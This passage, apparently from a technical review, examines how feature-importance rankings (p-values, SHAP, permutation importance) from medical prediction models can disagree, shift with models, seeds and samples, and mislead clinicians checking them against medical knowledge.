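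Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Connectome-Based Biomarkers Predict Subclinical Depression*, come closer to comparing p-values with accuracy directly. They scanned 34 young adults with depressive symptoms too mild for a diagnosis and 40 controls, and measured how closely activity in each of 246 small brain areas followed activity in every other. They built 24 models, each using only the connections of one brain region. For each model, they left out one person at a time, used t-tests on the rest to pick connections with p below 0.05, and tested the model on the person left out.

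The average p-value of the chosen connections was almost the same in every region, between 0.025 and 0.031, but the models' accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 0.92. A region's average p-value therefore barely predicted how well its connections would classify people when used together. The best model, for the thalamus, correctly classified 31 of the 34 people with symptoms and 37 of the 40 controls, although picking the best of 24 regions after seeing the results favours regions that did well by chance.

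The p-values are a reason for caution. When there is no real difference, p-values below 0.05 are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so their average is 0.025. The thalamus has 16 of the small areas, so it has 3,800 possible connections, and about 190 of them should fall below 0.05 by chance. Zhu and colleagues found 90. If these are ordinary p-values, the chosen connections look much like what chance would produce, which is hard to reconcile with 92% accuracy. The paper also mentions a correction for multiple comparisons, and if the p-values already include it, this objection no longer applies.

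### The most important features of a voice

In *Relative importance of speech and voice features in the classification of schizophrenia* (2023), Berardi, Brosch and colleagues ranked features by importance and then tested them for group differences. They recorded 20 people with schizophrenia spectrum disorder, 20 with major depression and 20 controls describing four pictures each, for a total of 240 recordings. They trained a model for each pair of groups, computed permutation importance, and took the top quarter of the features in each model. Together the three lists contained 12 features.

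Of these 12, nine differed between people with depression and controls at p < 0.05, and eight differed between people with schizophrenia and controls. One, a measure of the sound spectrum called MFCC2, differed in neither comparison. The table shows some of the mismatches.

| Feature | Depression vs controls, p | In that model's top quarter? | Schizophrenia vs controls, p | In that model's top quarter? |
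|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses per minute | <0.001 | yes | <0.001 | yes |
| Variation in pitch | 0.849 | yes | 0.011 | yes |
| Skewness of voice clarity | 0.022 | yes | 0.845 | yes |
| Variation in voice clarity | <0.001 | no | 0.001 | yes |
| MFCC2 | 0.503 | no | 0.211 | no |

Variation in pitch was among the most important features for detecting depression, although it differed by only 1.4% between people with depression and controls. Variation in voice clarity had the strongest group difference of all 12 features for depression, but it wasn't in the top quarter by importance in the depression model. Other features may have carried the same information, but Berardi and colleagues didn't test this.

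MFCC2 is probably not a real mismatch, although it looks like the clearest one. It was important only in the model that distinguishes schizophrenia from depression. Compared with controls, it was 1.7% lower in depression and 3.6% higher in schizophrenia, so the two patient groups may well differ from each other, though the published comparison doesn't include that pair.

The counts of nine and eight are also probably too high. The p-values match a test that treats all 160 recordings in a comparison as independent, even though each person made four. That usually makes p-values too small. With a standard correction for 24 comparisons, only five would remain significant.

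Accuracy was higher with a model that can use products of up to three features than with a linear model, which suggests that combinations of features matter. It rose from 0.736 to 0.920 for depression, and from 0.653 to 0.932 for schizophrenia against depression. A flexible model can also learn to recognise individual speakers, as in the Parkinson's recordings, but Berardi and colleagues say they took account of who was speaking when they divided the data. If they kept all of each person's recordings together, the improvement is fairly good evidence of interactions between features, though it comes from only 40 people per model.

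### An accuracy of 0.89 with no group difference

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much wider gap in *A Diagnosis Model of Typhoon‐Related Post‐Traumatic Stress Disorder*. They scanned 60 survivors of a 2014 typhoon in southern China, 27 with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 33 without. For each of 72 bundles of nerve fibres, they measured fibre density, bundle size, and the two combined, giving 216 features. None differed significantly between the groups. A random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) using 146 of the features still had a reported accuracy of 0.89 and an AUC of 0.95.

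This could happen in a sound model. Calcium and parathyroid hormone in the earlier example did not differ between groups, yet together they classified everyone correctly. Small differences in many features can also add up, and a t-test with 60 people would miss most of them. But the paper's numbers suggest overfitting or an error in the evaluation.

Zhang and colleagues removed features one at a time and kept the set with the best cross-validated macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two groups. The best score appears to be 0.505, though the caption that reports it is garbled, and guessing gives about 0.5. The final model, which used the selected features, was supposedly right 89% of the time. A second model, which also had to identify 30 people who hadn't been through the typhoon, reached 0.402 during selection, where guessing gives about 0.33, and 0.99 in the final evaluation.

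The paper doesn't describe choosing the features separately within each training set, so the test data may have influenced the choice. But dropping 70 of 216 features is mild selection, and it probably couldn't raise performance from chance to 89% by itself. One possible explanation is that the final evaluation included people the forest had trained on, since random forests fit their training data almost perfectly.

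The accuracy also doesn't fit the size of the groups. The reported sensitivity is 0.97 and the specificity 0.71. With 27 patients and 33 controls, that makes

(0.97 × 27 + 0.71 × 33) / 60 = 0.83

and not 0.89. The figures would roughly fit a test in which 70% of people belonged to the group counted as positive. The 63 people without PTSD make up 70% of the whole sample of 90, so the labels or the groups may have been different from the ones described.

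The feature with the highest SHAP value was a fibre bundle on the right side of the brain involved in attention. Zhang and colleagues say this fits the hypervigilance of people with PTSD. They also write that patients had alterations in the important circuits that the other survivors didn't, although their own tests found no significant difference between these two groups. The explanation makes clinical sense, but the model may have learned nothing about PTSD.

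### Comparing groups that the model created

Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, use group differences to support a ranking. One of their datasets records eight features and diabetes status for 768 Pima women in the United States. They trained a neural network, found simple rules in its internal representation of the patients, and used an attribution method to rank the features by their influence on each rule. Glucose ranked first, followed by BMI and age.

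They then computed Cohen's d for each feature. The absolute values were 1.47 for glucose, 1.45 for BMI, 0.93 for age and 0.72 for blood pressure. Values above 0.8 are conventionally considered large. They conclude that the features "capture genuine clinical differences rather than statistical artifacts".

However, this comparison is between the women whom the rule classified as low-risk and everyone else, not between women with and without diabetes. A feature that strongly influences the rule will almost always differ between the groups that the rule creates, whether or not it is related to diabetes.

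An example with random numbers shows this. Suppose a model adds two columns of random numbers and labels the half of the people with the higher totals as diabetic. The labels are worthless, but people with high totals tend to have high numbers in both columns, so Cohen's d between the two labelled groups is 1.37 for each column. If the model used only one column, d would be 2.65. Both would be large clinical effects by the paper's standard.

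The same circularity affects the low-ranked features. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues found smaller group differences for insulin and for a score based on family history, and say this explains why those features rank lower. The low rankings could just as well explain the small differences, since a rule that makes little use of insulin will tend to produce groups with similar insulin levels.

If a feature ranked first but hardly differed between the predicted groups, one might suspect that the attribution method had misdescribed the model's rule. Large differences in the top-ranked features are therefore some evidence that the ranking is faithful to the model, but not that the model's rule is medically right.

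The study could have compared women who had diabetes with women who didn't, since its dataset contains the diagnoses. It used them to measure the accuracy of its rules. A rule that predicts diabetes when glucose is above 127.5 mg/dL and BMI is above 29.8 had an AUC of 0.83 on held-out women, which is evidence that the rule can distinguish the two groups. Glucose would certainly differ between women with and without diabetes, though partly because doctors use glucose to diagnose it.

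Lotfian Delouee and colleagues repeated the calculation on a telephone survey of 253,680 American adults. The predicted groups differed most in self-rated general health (1.81) and high blood pressure (1.22), and they point out that diabetes prevention guidelines stress the same risk factors. The survey's size doesn't solve the problem that the rule again defined the groups.

### Two orders side by side

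Many medical papers include both a table comparing patients with controls and a SHAP ranking, so readers can compare the two. In *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) predict which people aged 35 to 45 have calcium in their heart arteries, an early sign of heart disease. They used 20 candidate features from routine check-ups and a training set of 144 people with calcium and 2,981 without.

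Li and colleagues selected 13 of the features using LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks weights and sets the least useful to zero. They then fitted a logistic regression and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. Age ranked first, followed by sex, hypertension, pulse and fatty liver disease.

Their table of group differences lists a p-value of "<0.01" for 19 of the 20 features, so p-values can't rank them. The table below instead uses the AUC of each feature alone. For a yes/no feature, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two groups' proportions. For the others, it is a rough estimate from the published medians and quartiles, assuming roughly normal distributions (after taking logarithms, for triglycerides). A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between two features means little.

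| Feature | With calcium | Without calcium | AUC alone | Place in SHAP ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 43 | 40 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Creatinine (µmol/L) | 83.7 | 72.0 | 0.73 | 6–13 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 88 | 77 | 0.72 | 6–13 |
| Male sex | 87% | 48% | 0.69 | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 133.5 | 121 | 0.69 | 6–13 |
| Hypertension | 56% | 19% | 0.68 | 3 |
| Uric acid (µmol/L) | 392.5 | 331 | 0.68 | 6–13 |
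| Triglycerides (mmol/L) | 1.69 | 1.18 | 0.67 | not in model |
| Drinks alcohol | 67% | 34% | 0.66 | 6–13 |
| BMI (kg/m²) | 26.9 | 24.6 | 0.66 | not in model |
| Fasting glucose (mmol/L) | 5.25 | 4.98 | 0.62 | not in model |
| Filtration rate (mL/min/1.73 m²) | 101.5 | 106.9 | 0.62 | not in model |
| HDL cholesterol (mmol/L) | 1.27 | 1.38 | 0.62 | not in model |
| Smokes | 40% | 18% | 0.61 | 6–13 |
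| Urea (mmol/L) | 4.54 | 4.19 | 0.59 | not in model |
| Fatty liver disease | 49% | 31% | 0.59 | 5 |
| LDL cholesterol (mmol/L) | 3.02 | 2.82 | 0.58 | 6–13 |
| Diabetes | 14% | 3% | 0.56 | 6–13 |
| Total cholesterol (mmol/L) | 4.92 | 4.76 | 0.55 | not in model |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | 79 | 80 | 0.52 | 4 |

Age ranks first in both rankings, and sex and hypertension are near the top of both. The other two features in the model's top five rank 16th and last when judged alone.

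Pulse hardly differs between people with and without calcium (p = 0.39), so if its weight in the model isn't just chance, the model must be using it in combination with other features. It could plausibly do this in two ways, which have opposite signs. Women usually have a slightly faster pulse than men, and 87% of the people with calcium are men, so one would expect the group with calcium to have a slower pulse than it does. Among people of the same sex, a fast pulse would then be a sign of calcium. But pulse also tends to rise with blood pressure, which is higher in people with calcium, so one would expect them to have a faster pulse than they do. Among people with the same blood pressure, a slow pulse would then be the sign. The ranking doesn't show which explanation is right, because a mean absolute SHAP value has no sign. Li and colleagues suggest that pulse may reflect the nervous system's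 control of the heart, stiffness of the arteries or fitness, but that explanation would fit a weight in either direction.

**Diabetes and fatty liver disease.** Diabetes looks like the stronger risk factor. The odds of having calcium are 5.5 times higher in people with diabetes than in people without it, compared with 2.1 times for fatty liver disease. But only 3% of the training set has diabetes, while 32% has fatty liver disease. In a logistic regression, the mean absolute SHAP value of a yes/no feature is the size of its weight times 2p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of people who have it. With the logarithms of these odds ratios as weights, the values are

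- diabetes: 1.70 × 0.065 = 0.11
- fatty liver disease: 0.73 × 0.436 = 0.32

The actual weights will differ, because the model adjusts each feature for the others. Still, the calculation shows how a rare but serious risk factor can rank low. The SHAP value would be about 1.65 for someone with diabetes and 0.49 for someone with fatty liver disease, so a clinician who thought the model undervalued diabetes could be wrong about the patients who have it.

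Creatinine and diastolic blood pressure rank second and third when each feature is assessed alone, but fall outside the model's top five. Both overlap with features that rank higher in the model. If men's creatinine is about 20 µmol/L above women's, which is typical, the larger share of men among people with calcium would account for about 8 of the 11.7 µmol/L difference between the groups. Diastolic pressure overlaps with systolic pressure and hypertension, and the model divides the importance among the three.

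The seven features that LASSO dropped all differ between the groups at p < 0.01. Li and colleagues attribute the removal of the filtration rate to overlap with other features, not to a lack of biological relevance. This is convincing, since the rate is calculated from creatinine, age and sex, which are already in the model. Adding it back changed the AUC on the test set by only 0.002. Overlap probably also explains why LASSO dropped BMI and triglycerides, but Li and colleagues didn't report a test of either one by itself.

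The complete model had an AUC of 0.771 on the test set (95% confidence interval 0.713 to 0.824). Age alone had an AUC of about 0.74 on the training set. The other 12 features may therefore add little, in which case most of the ranking just orders small contributions.

The direction of an effect can also conflict with clinical knowledge. In *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), which describes a model of prediabetes and diabetes based on a US health survey, a larger waist lowered the predicted risk of prediabetes. The paper attributes this to overlap with features that combine age with other measurements. Another possible explanation is that a large waist lowers the predicted risk of prediabetes because it indicates diabetes instead, as very high glucose does in the same model. The SHAP values for the diabetes category would help to distinguish the two explanations, since a large waist should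 raise them if the second is correct.

A group difference can also disappear when a model is tested at another hospital. In *A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 829 people treated for a liver abscess to predict whose infection would return. The most influential features were procalcitonin (a blood marker of bacterial infection), a score of organ damage, and diabetes. In the training set, 65% of the people whose abscess came back had diabetes, compared with 39% of the others. In the external validation hospital, the figures were 48% and 51%.

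That hospital had only 21 recurrences, so the true gap there could be anywhere from 20 points in the same direction as in the training data to 27 points in the opposite direction. Even 20 points is less than the 25 in the training data. The model still had an AUC of 0.904 there, higher than the 0.868 on test patients from the original hospitals, although one of its three leading markers, a well-known risk factor, no longer separated the groups. Procalcitonin and the organ damage score still differed strongly between the groups. Cancer differed even more than before, with 9 of the 21 people with a recurrence having it, against 1 of the other 86.

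## Does the same data always give the same ranking?

The ranking that put pulse fourth among the predictors of coronary calcium came from one logistic regression, one attribution method and one training set. Another team with the same patients could have made other defensible choices and got a different order. The most important choices are the attribution method, the version of SHAP, the model, and which patients end up in the sample.

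### The attribution method

In *Explaining patient-level prediction models using permutation feature importance and SHAP*, Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues (2022) ranked the features of one fixed model in three ways. The model, a logistic regression with 50 features and an AUC of 0.78, used Dutch general practice records to predict which patients aged 60 or over would die within 90 days of a visit. Of 289,082 patients, 5,623 (1.9%) died.

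The researchers ranked the features by the size of their coefficients, by permutation importance and by mean absolute SHAP value. The three top-five lists contained nine different features, and only two, an infected corneal ulcer and a vascular disorder of the pelvis, were in all three. Temozolomide, a drug for brain tumours, ranked 13th by coefficient, 4th by permutation importance and 11th by SHAP. Goserelin, a hormone drug used mostly for prostate cancer, ranked 45th, 27th and 4th. A doctor who expected cancer drugs to predict death would have found temozolomide in the top five by permutation importance, goserelin by SHAP and neither by coefficient.

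Some of this disagreement probably comes from the set-up. Markus and colleagues measured permutation importance by the loss of accuracy, but predicting survival for everyone is already 98.1% accurate here, so shuffling a column can hardly change the accuracy. They also averaged the SHAP values over only 1,000 patients, so a rarely used drug's average SHAP value can depend on whether a handful of the people who take it are in that group.

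The methods would disagree even without these problems, because they measure different things. Suppose a model's output is the value of a real marker plus half the value of a feature made of random numbers, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The random feature gets a third of the total mean absolute SHAP value, because it moves the output. Its permutation importance in new patients is zero, because the shuffled random numbers predict the diagnosis as well as the originals.

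Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, report an extreme case. In their model, which predicts diabetes from 353,680 records, high blood pressure ranked first of 12 features by SHAP and last by permutation importance. They attribute this to overlap between features, because the model could still use related columns, including a separate one for hypertension, when they shuffled the blood pressure column. The two rankings tended to run in opposite directions (correlation −0.46), but with 12 features this could easily be chance (p = 0.14). Their other figures are inconsistent, since they give a correlation of 0.24 a larger p-value than one of 0.15, which can't be right if both compare the same 12 features.

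*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named this phenomenon and proposed ways to measure it, such as the share of top-ranked features that two rankings have in common. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) used this measure on data from two Australian hospitals in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*. One set of models predicted whether an adult on a ward would trigger an emergency alert within eight hours, and the other predicted whether a child would be readmitted within 30 days.

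For the neural networks, the researchers compared SHAP with deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output back through the network's layers and divides it among the inputs. In the first training run on the ward data, both methods ranked the same five features highest, but in a different order. Oxygen saturation was first by SHAP and third by deep Taylor decomposition. On the readmission data, the two top-five lists shared three features.

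Agreement was much lower for individual patients. Across all methods and five training runs, the most important feature was the same for 84% of the ward patients and 55% of the children. The top two features were the same for 20% of the ward patients and less than 1% of the children. Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the trained models as well as between the attribution methods. But doctors see explanations for individual patients, for which agreement is lowest.

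*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) compared SHAP with LIME for five models and four stages of liver disease. The two methods shared between one and four of their top five features.

Different methods sometimes give very similar rankings, as SHAP and permutation importance did in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Assess Post-COVID-19 Glycemic Control in Diabetic Patients*. The top three features by permutation importance were BMI, insulin use before the COVID-19 infection, and zip code. The agreement makes it more likely that the model relies on zip code, but it doesn't show that zip code is a sign of poor glucose control.

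### Two versions of SHAP

Two teams can compute SHAP values for the same model and the same patients and get different rankings, because SHAP values depend on v(S), the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. One team may average the output over the whole population, while the other averages only over people who share the known values.

Suppose the model is f = x₁, and the table also contains a feature x₂ that the model ignores. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. With two features, the SHAP value of x₂ is the average of what it adds when revealed first and when revealed second:

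φ₂ = ½ × [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½ × [v({1,2}) − v({1})]

Revealing x₂ second adds nothing, because x₁ has already fixed the output. If we average over the whole population, revealing x₂ first adds nothing either, so φ₂ = 0 and x₁ gets all the credit. But among people who share a given x₂, the average of x₁ is 0.8·x₂. If we average over those people instead, revealing x₂ first moves the expected output from 0 to 0.8·x₂, and the values are

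φ₂ = ½ × 0.8·x₂ = 0.4·x₂

φ₁ = x₁ − 0.4·x₂

The standard deviations of these two values are 0.40 and 0.72, so x₂ gets 0.40 / 1.12 = 36% of the total mean absolute SHAP value, even though changing x₂ would never change a prediction.

Chen and colleagues call the population version true to the model and the conditional version true to the data. They show the difference on a US health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out BMI. BMI had no importance in the population version. It had some in the conditional version because it is correlated with features the model uses. A medical paper that used the conditional version could therefore list BMI among the important features of a model that doesn't use it.

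Chen and colleagues think the conditional version can expose a model that depends on a forbidden feature, such as race, through other columns that stand in for it. They also think it can help in the search for genes. They took real gene activity data from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. When they explained a LASSO model, the conditional version found more of the 40, because LASSO tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Switching to Elastic Net also helped, because this form of regression shares the weight among correlated genes and so spreads the credit by itself.

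The conditional version will often favour the agreement argument because known markers of a disease tend to be correlated. If a model uses one marker, the conditional version will assign some importance to the others.

### Reference patients

SHAP values also depend on which patients the researcher uses for comparison. In the linear formula, φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ), the mean comes from a set of reference patients, often called background data. The table shows SHAP values for the invented kidney model's prediction for person 5, calculated with three different reference groups.

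| | All eight people | The four controls | The four patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds of the reference group | 0 | −1.25 | +1.25 |
| Creatinine | −1.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Muscle mass | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Age | +0.65 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Haemoglobin | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Log-odds for person 5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

All three columns are correct answers to different questions. Person 5's creatinine is the same as the average control's, so it doesn't help explain why person 5 has a higher risk than a healthy person. It is well below the average patient's, so it counts strongly against the disease in the last column.

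Changing the reference group can also change the ranking for the whole model, without any change to the model itself. Suppose the researchers use a reference group of healthy volunteers with an average age of 25 and the same average creatinine, muscle mass and haemoglobin as the eight people in the table. All eight are much older than 25, so the mean absolute SHAP value of age rises from 0.33 to 1.80. Age moves from third place to first, ahead of creatinine at 1.50.

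Researchers often draw the reference patients at random, which adds some noise to the ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured this noise on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 30 measurements of cell nuclei from each of 569 samples. They explained a single neural network 20 times, each time with a different set of 50 reference samples. They called a pair of features unstable if its order differed in more than 10% of comparisons. Of the 435 pairs, 47 were unstable with 50 reference samples and 18 with 200. When they instead retrained the network 20 times, 380 pairs were unstable.

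### Models with nearly the same accuracy

Many different models can fit the same data almost equally well, and they may use different features. Suppose two markers each have a Cohen's d of 1 and are correlated at 0.95 within each group, as haemoglobin and haematocrit might be. A model that weights them equally has an AUC of 0.763, and a model that uses only one of them has an AUC of 0.760, whichever one it is. The first marker's share of the total mean absolute SHAP value can therefore be 50%, 100% or 0%, while the AUC changes by no more than 0.003.

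For this reason, Fisher and colleagues recommend studying a whole class of models. Their method finds the smallest and largest reliance on a feature among all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. If the smallest reliance ratio is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature. If the ratios range from 1 to something large, some good models rely on the feature and others don't.

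Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, applied a similar idea to deaths in intensive care. They predicted who would die within 24 hours from 21 features such as age, vital signs and blood tests. They fitted a logistic regression to 17,000 patients and then generated 350 variants of it that satisfied

loss of the variant ≤ 1.05 × loss of the best model

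They computed importance on another 3,000 patients, using a kind of Shapley value that divides the reduction in prediction error among the features. They averaged each feature's importance over the 350 models and gave a 95% prediction interval, the range in which its importance in another model of this kind would probably fall.

The top of the ranking was fairly stable. Six of the seven features with the highest SHAP values in the best model were also in the top seven on average. The features in fifth to seventh place were so similar in importance that their order meant little, and the importance of the last five couldn't be distinguished from zero.

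Creatinine's rank was less stable. It ranked 14th by SHAP in the best model and 13th on average, but it was in the top seven in 19 of the 350 models. In those 19, haemoglobin and haematocrit ranked lower than usual. Kidney failure, which raises creatinine, is a well-known danger sign in intensive care, so a clinician could decide that a rank of 14th conflicts with medical knowledge and a rank of sixth or seventh agrees with it, even though the models that gave these ranks had almost the same loss.

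The count of 19 models depends on how Ning and colleagues generated the variants, so it doesn't measure how often a researcher would get such a ranking by accident. The 5% tolerance is a convention, and a wider one would give wider ranges. Their treatment of negative importances is also questionable. When a feature overlapped strongly with others and had a negative importance, they dropped the minus sign because they hypothesised that large negative values are artefacts of correlation. If the hypothesis is wrong, some features that made predictions worse will look useful.

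Other studies found less variation. *Shapley variable importance cloud for machine learning models* (2022) extended the method to neural networks that predict death within 30 days. Most features that were important on average were also important in the best single network, though their order differed slightly. Alalawi's three tree-based models of hepatitis C ranked the features very similarly, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.96. But with 12 features, the first and fourth could swap places and the correlation would still be 0.94. The three ADNI models agreed on the top feature but differed below it.

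### Which patients are in the sample

A different sample of patients from the same hospital would also change the ranking, and by a lot if the samples were small. Suppose two independent markers have true Cohen's d values of 1.0 and 0.8. With 50 patients and 50 controls, each estimate of d has a standard error of about 0.21, so the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.30, which is more than the true gap of 0.2. The weaker marker would rank first in about a quarter of such samples, compared with about 2% of samples with 500 people in each group.

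Researchers rarely have several samples, so they use the bootstrap to imitate them. They draw rows from their table at random, putting each row back after drawing it, until they have as many rows as the original table. They then refit the model and rank the features again. Repeating the whole process several hundred times gives a range of ranks for each feature, such as "second to seventh".

Testing whether a ranking is stable requires refitting the model each time the data are resampled. Caraker and colleagues tested a shortcut on simulated data, resampling only the patients they were explaining and not refitting the model. When the correlation between features was 0.5, their order still differed in about 16% of comparisons, the same as without resampling. The shortcut measures the noise in the average SHAP value, but most of the variation comes from fitting the model.

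Researchers trained XGBoost 50 times on the same breast cancer patients, changing only the seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The ranking was unstable for 102 of the 435 pairs of features. When they also changed which patients were in the training and test sets, it was unstable for 162 pairs. In another experiment, they removed all randomness from training and gave each of 50 models a different 80% of the rows. This made 45 pairs unstable, compared with 67 when they used the same rows and let the training be random. Any two of these subsets share about 80% of their rows, so rankings from completely new samples would probably differ more.

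Class imbalance and missing values, both common in medical data, make rankings less stable. In simulations with equal numbers of cases and controls, 7 of 20 pairs of correlated features were unstable. This rose to 19 with three controls per case and to all 20 with five. In a similar simulation, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20. Alalawi's hepatitis data has 540 controls and 75 people with liver disease, so a test set with a fifth of the data contains about 15 people with the disease, divided among three stages.

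Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* that models with low accuracy can still be useful for ranking features. They compared rankings from three synthetic and six real datasets with rankings from versions of those datasets that had fewer patients or fewer features. Checking a ranking's stability directly is therefore more sensible than inferring it from the AUC.

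### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues also proved that no ranking method can fully solve the problem when features are interchangeable. They consider all the models that a training procedure might produce and define three properties of a ranking.

- It is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
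- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties.

The theorem's only assumption is the Rashomon property, which holds when, for any two features in a correlated group, there is a model in which the first has the higher attribution and another in which the second does. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

To prove the theorem, suppose a ranking has all three properties, and take two measurements of the same nucleus, its perimeter and its area. Because the ranking is complete, it must put one above the other, say perimeter above area. Because it is stable, this order must be the same for every model. But area has the higher attribution in at least one model, and a ranking faithful to that model must put area first, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step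 of a proof.

The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption. Caraker and colleagues show that the assumption holds if the two features are statistically interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns would leave the joint distribution of the features and the diagnosis unchanged. Swapping the roles of the two features in any model that relies more on perimeter then gives an exactly as accurate model that relies more on area. If the training procedure does not favor either feature, each order comes up half the time.

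Boosted trees can rank perimeter and area differently when trained on the same data with different random seeds. If the first tree splits on perimeter, it captures much of the information that perimeter and area share, so later trees gain less from splitting on area. With another seed, the first tree may split on area instead. LASSO tends to be more extreme, keeping one of the two and giving the other a weight of zero. A random forest builds its trees independently, so the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

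Two highly correlated features often change order only if they are also about equally useful, so the phrase "under collinearity" in the paper's subtitle is a little too broad. The mean area of the nuclei and the mean number of concave points on their outlines have a correlation of 0.82, but their order differed in only 2% of comparisons because one was clearly more important.

Caraker and colleagues then asked whether published SHAP rankings of the breast cancer data would stay the same after retraining. The table shows how often two of their 50 XGBoost models ranked a pair of features in opposite orders ("worst" is the average of the three largest values in a sample). Random ordering would give 50%.

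| Pair of features | Correlation | Order differed |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |

They say published studies present all four rankings as stable, but they don't name the studies. The table is therefore an estimate of how stable any such ranking would be, not a replication of particular papers. Each of the 50 models also had its own training and test patients, so some of the variation comes from differences between the patients sampled.

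A survey of 77 public datasets found at least one unstable pair of correlated features in 52 of them (68%). One unstable pair is easy to find in a dataset with hundreds of pairs. The survey also found instability in six of nine "healthcare-related" datasets, but one of the nine is about predicting software defects.

### Ties, groups and averages

The theorem leaves researchers free to give up one of the three properties. Giving up completeness means reporting ties. Caraker and colleagues suggest training several models and computing, for each pair of features,

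Z = |mean difference in attribution| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

where M is the number of models. If Z is below 1.96, the researcher reports a tie. With only five models, though, a tie may just mean that there were too few models to detect a real difference.

A related solution is to rank groups of features. A researcher could report that nucleus size is the most important factor without deciding whether radius, perimeter or area represents it best. The group's total is usually much more stable than the shares within it, for the same reason that adding up the SHAP values of haemoglobin and haematocrit restored their place in the ranking.

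The third option is to average the attributions over many models. On simulated data, averaging over 25 models cut the share of comparisons with a different order from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%. The number of models needed to bring the risk of a wrong order down to 5% is about

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true gap between the two features' average attributions and σ is the standard deviation of their difference from one model to another. For worst perimeter and worst area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula gives 120 models. Caraker and colleagues nevertheless report that the order never differed once they averaged 50 models. But they had trained only 50, so every average of 50 was the same average. With 25, the order still differed in 30% of comparisons.

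An averaged ranking also no longer describes the model a hospital would use. Suppose the chosen model relies almost entirely on area, but the average over 50 models shows area and perimeter tied. If the laboratory then buys software that measures area differently, the hospital could not tell from the tie how badly the predictions could go wrong. To anticipate such errors, it needs a ranking that is faithful to its own model, even if another training run would have given a different one, whereas someone who wants to learn about the disease needs the average.

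Fixing the seed lets anyone who runs the same program on the same data get the same ranking, but the order of two interchangeable features is still arbitrary. Switching to another version of SHAP doesn't help either. In simulations with two equally important features, their order differed in about half of the comparisons, both with the default version and with one meant to break the link between the features.

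### Finding a ranking that agrees

A team that wants its model to agree with the literature has many rankings to choose from. Five models and three attribution methods give 15, and changing the seed, the reference patients or the version of SHAP can produce more. Even honest researchers can end up selecting a ranking this way, because they will probably look for a mistake or try another method if the first ranking looks odd, but stop if it looks right.

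In an earlier study from the same Australian hospitals, *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues compared top-five feature lists for readmission with predictors that senior healthcare administrators had suggested, such as earlier hospital stays, earlier emergency visits and age. By their count, the list from the coefficients of a logistic regression contained one of the suggested predictors, while the SHAP list and the deep Taylor list each contained at least three. The count for SHAP is generous, since it seems to treat the length of the stay and a same-day admission as versions of one suggested predictor. A team that required three matches would have rejected the logistic regression, which the researchers describe as the kind of model clinicians accept most readily, and approved the others.

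Reporting only the best of several rankings can greatly weaken the evidence. In the earlier example with 13 inputs, 7 of them known risk factors, a random ranking matched 18% of the time, and a match raised the probability that a model is sound from 50% to 84%. If the team tries three independent rankings and reports the best, an unsound model will match 45% of the time, and a match raises the probability to only 69%. With ten rankings, a match raises it to only 54%. The evidence would weaken less in practice because the rankings aren't independent, but a reader can't calculate how much without knowing how many the team tried.

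In each of the four breast cancer pairs that Caraker and colleagues compared with published rankings, the two features measure nearly the same thing, so a claim about the pair as a group would probably hold up better after retraining than a claim about which of the two ranks higher. But a claim about groups is also much easier to satisfy. All 30 features describe the size, shape or texture of cell nuclei, and pathologists use all three to recognise cancer, so every possible ranking would match what pathologists look for.

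## Can clinicians tell a sound model from a flawed one by its explanation?

Clinicians or the researchers who built the model usually decide whether a ranking agrees with medical knowledge. They can't see the model's workings directly, so they judge an explanation of the model. A ranking that looks right to them may come from a sound model, from a flawed model whose fault the ranking doesn't show, or from an explanation method that misdescribes the model.

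### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

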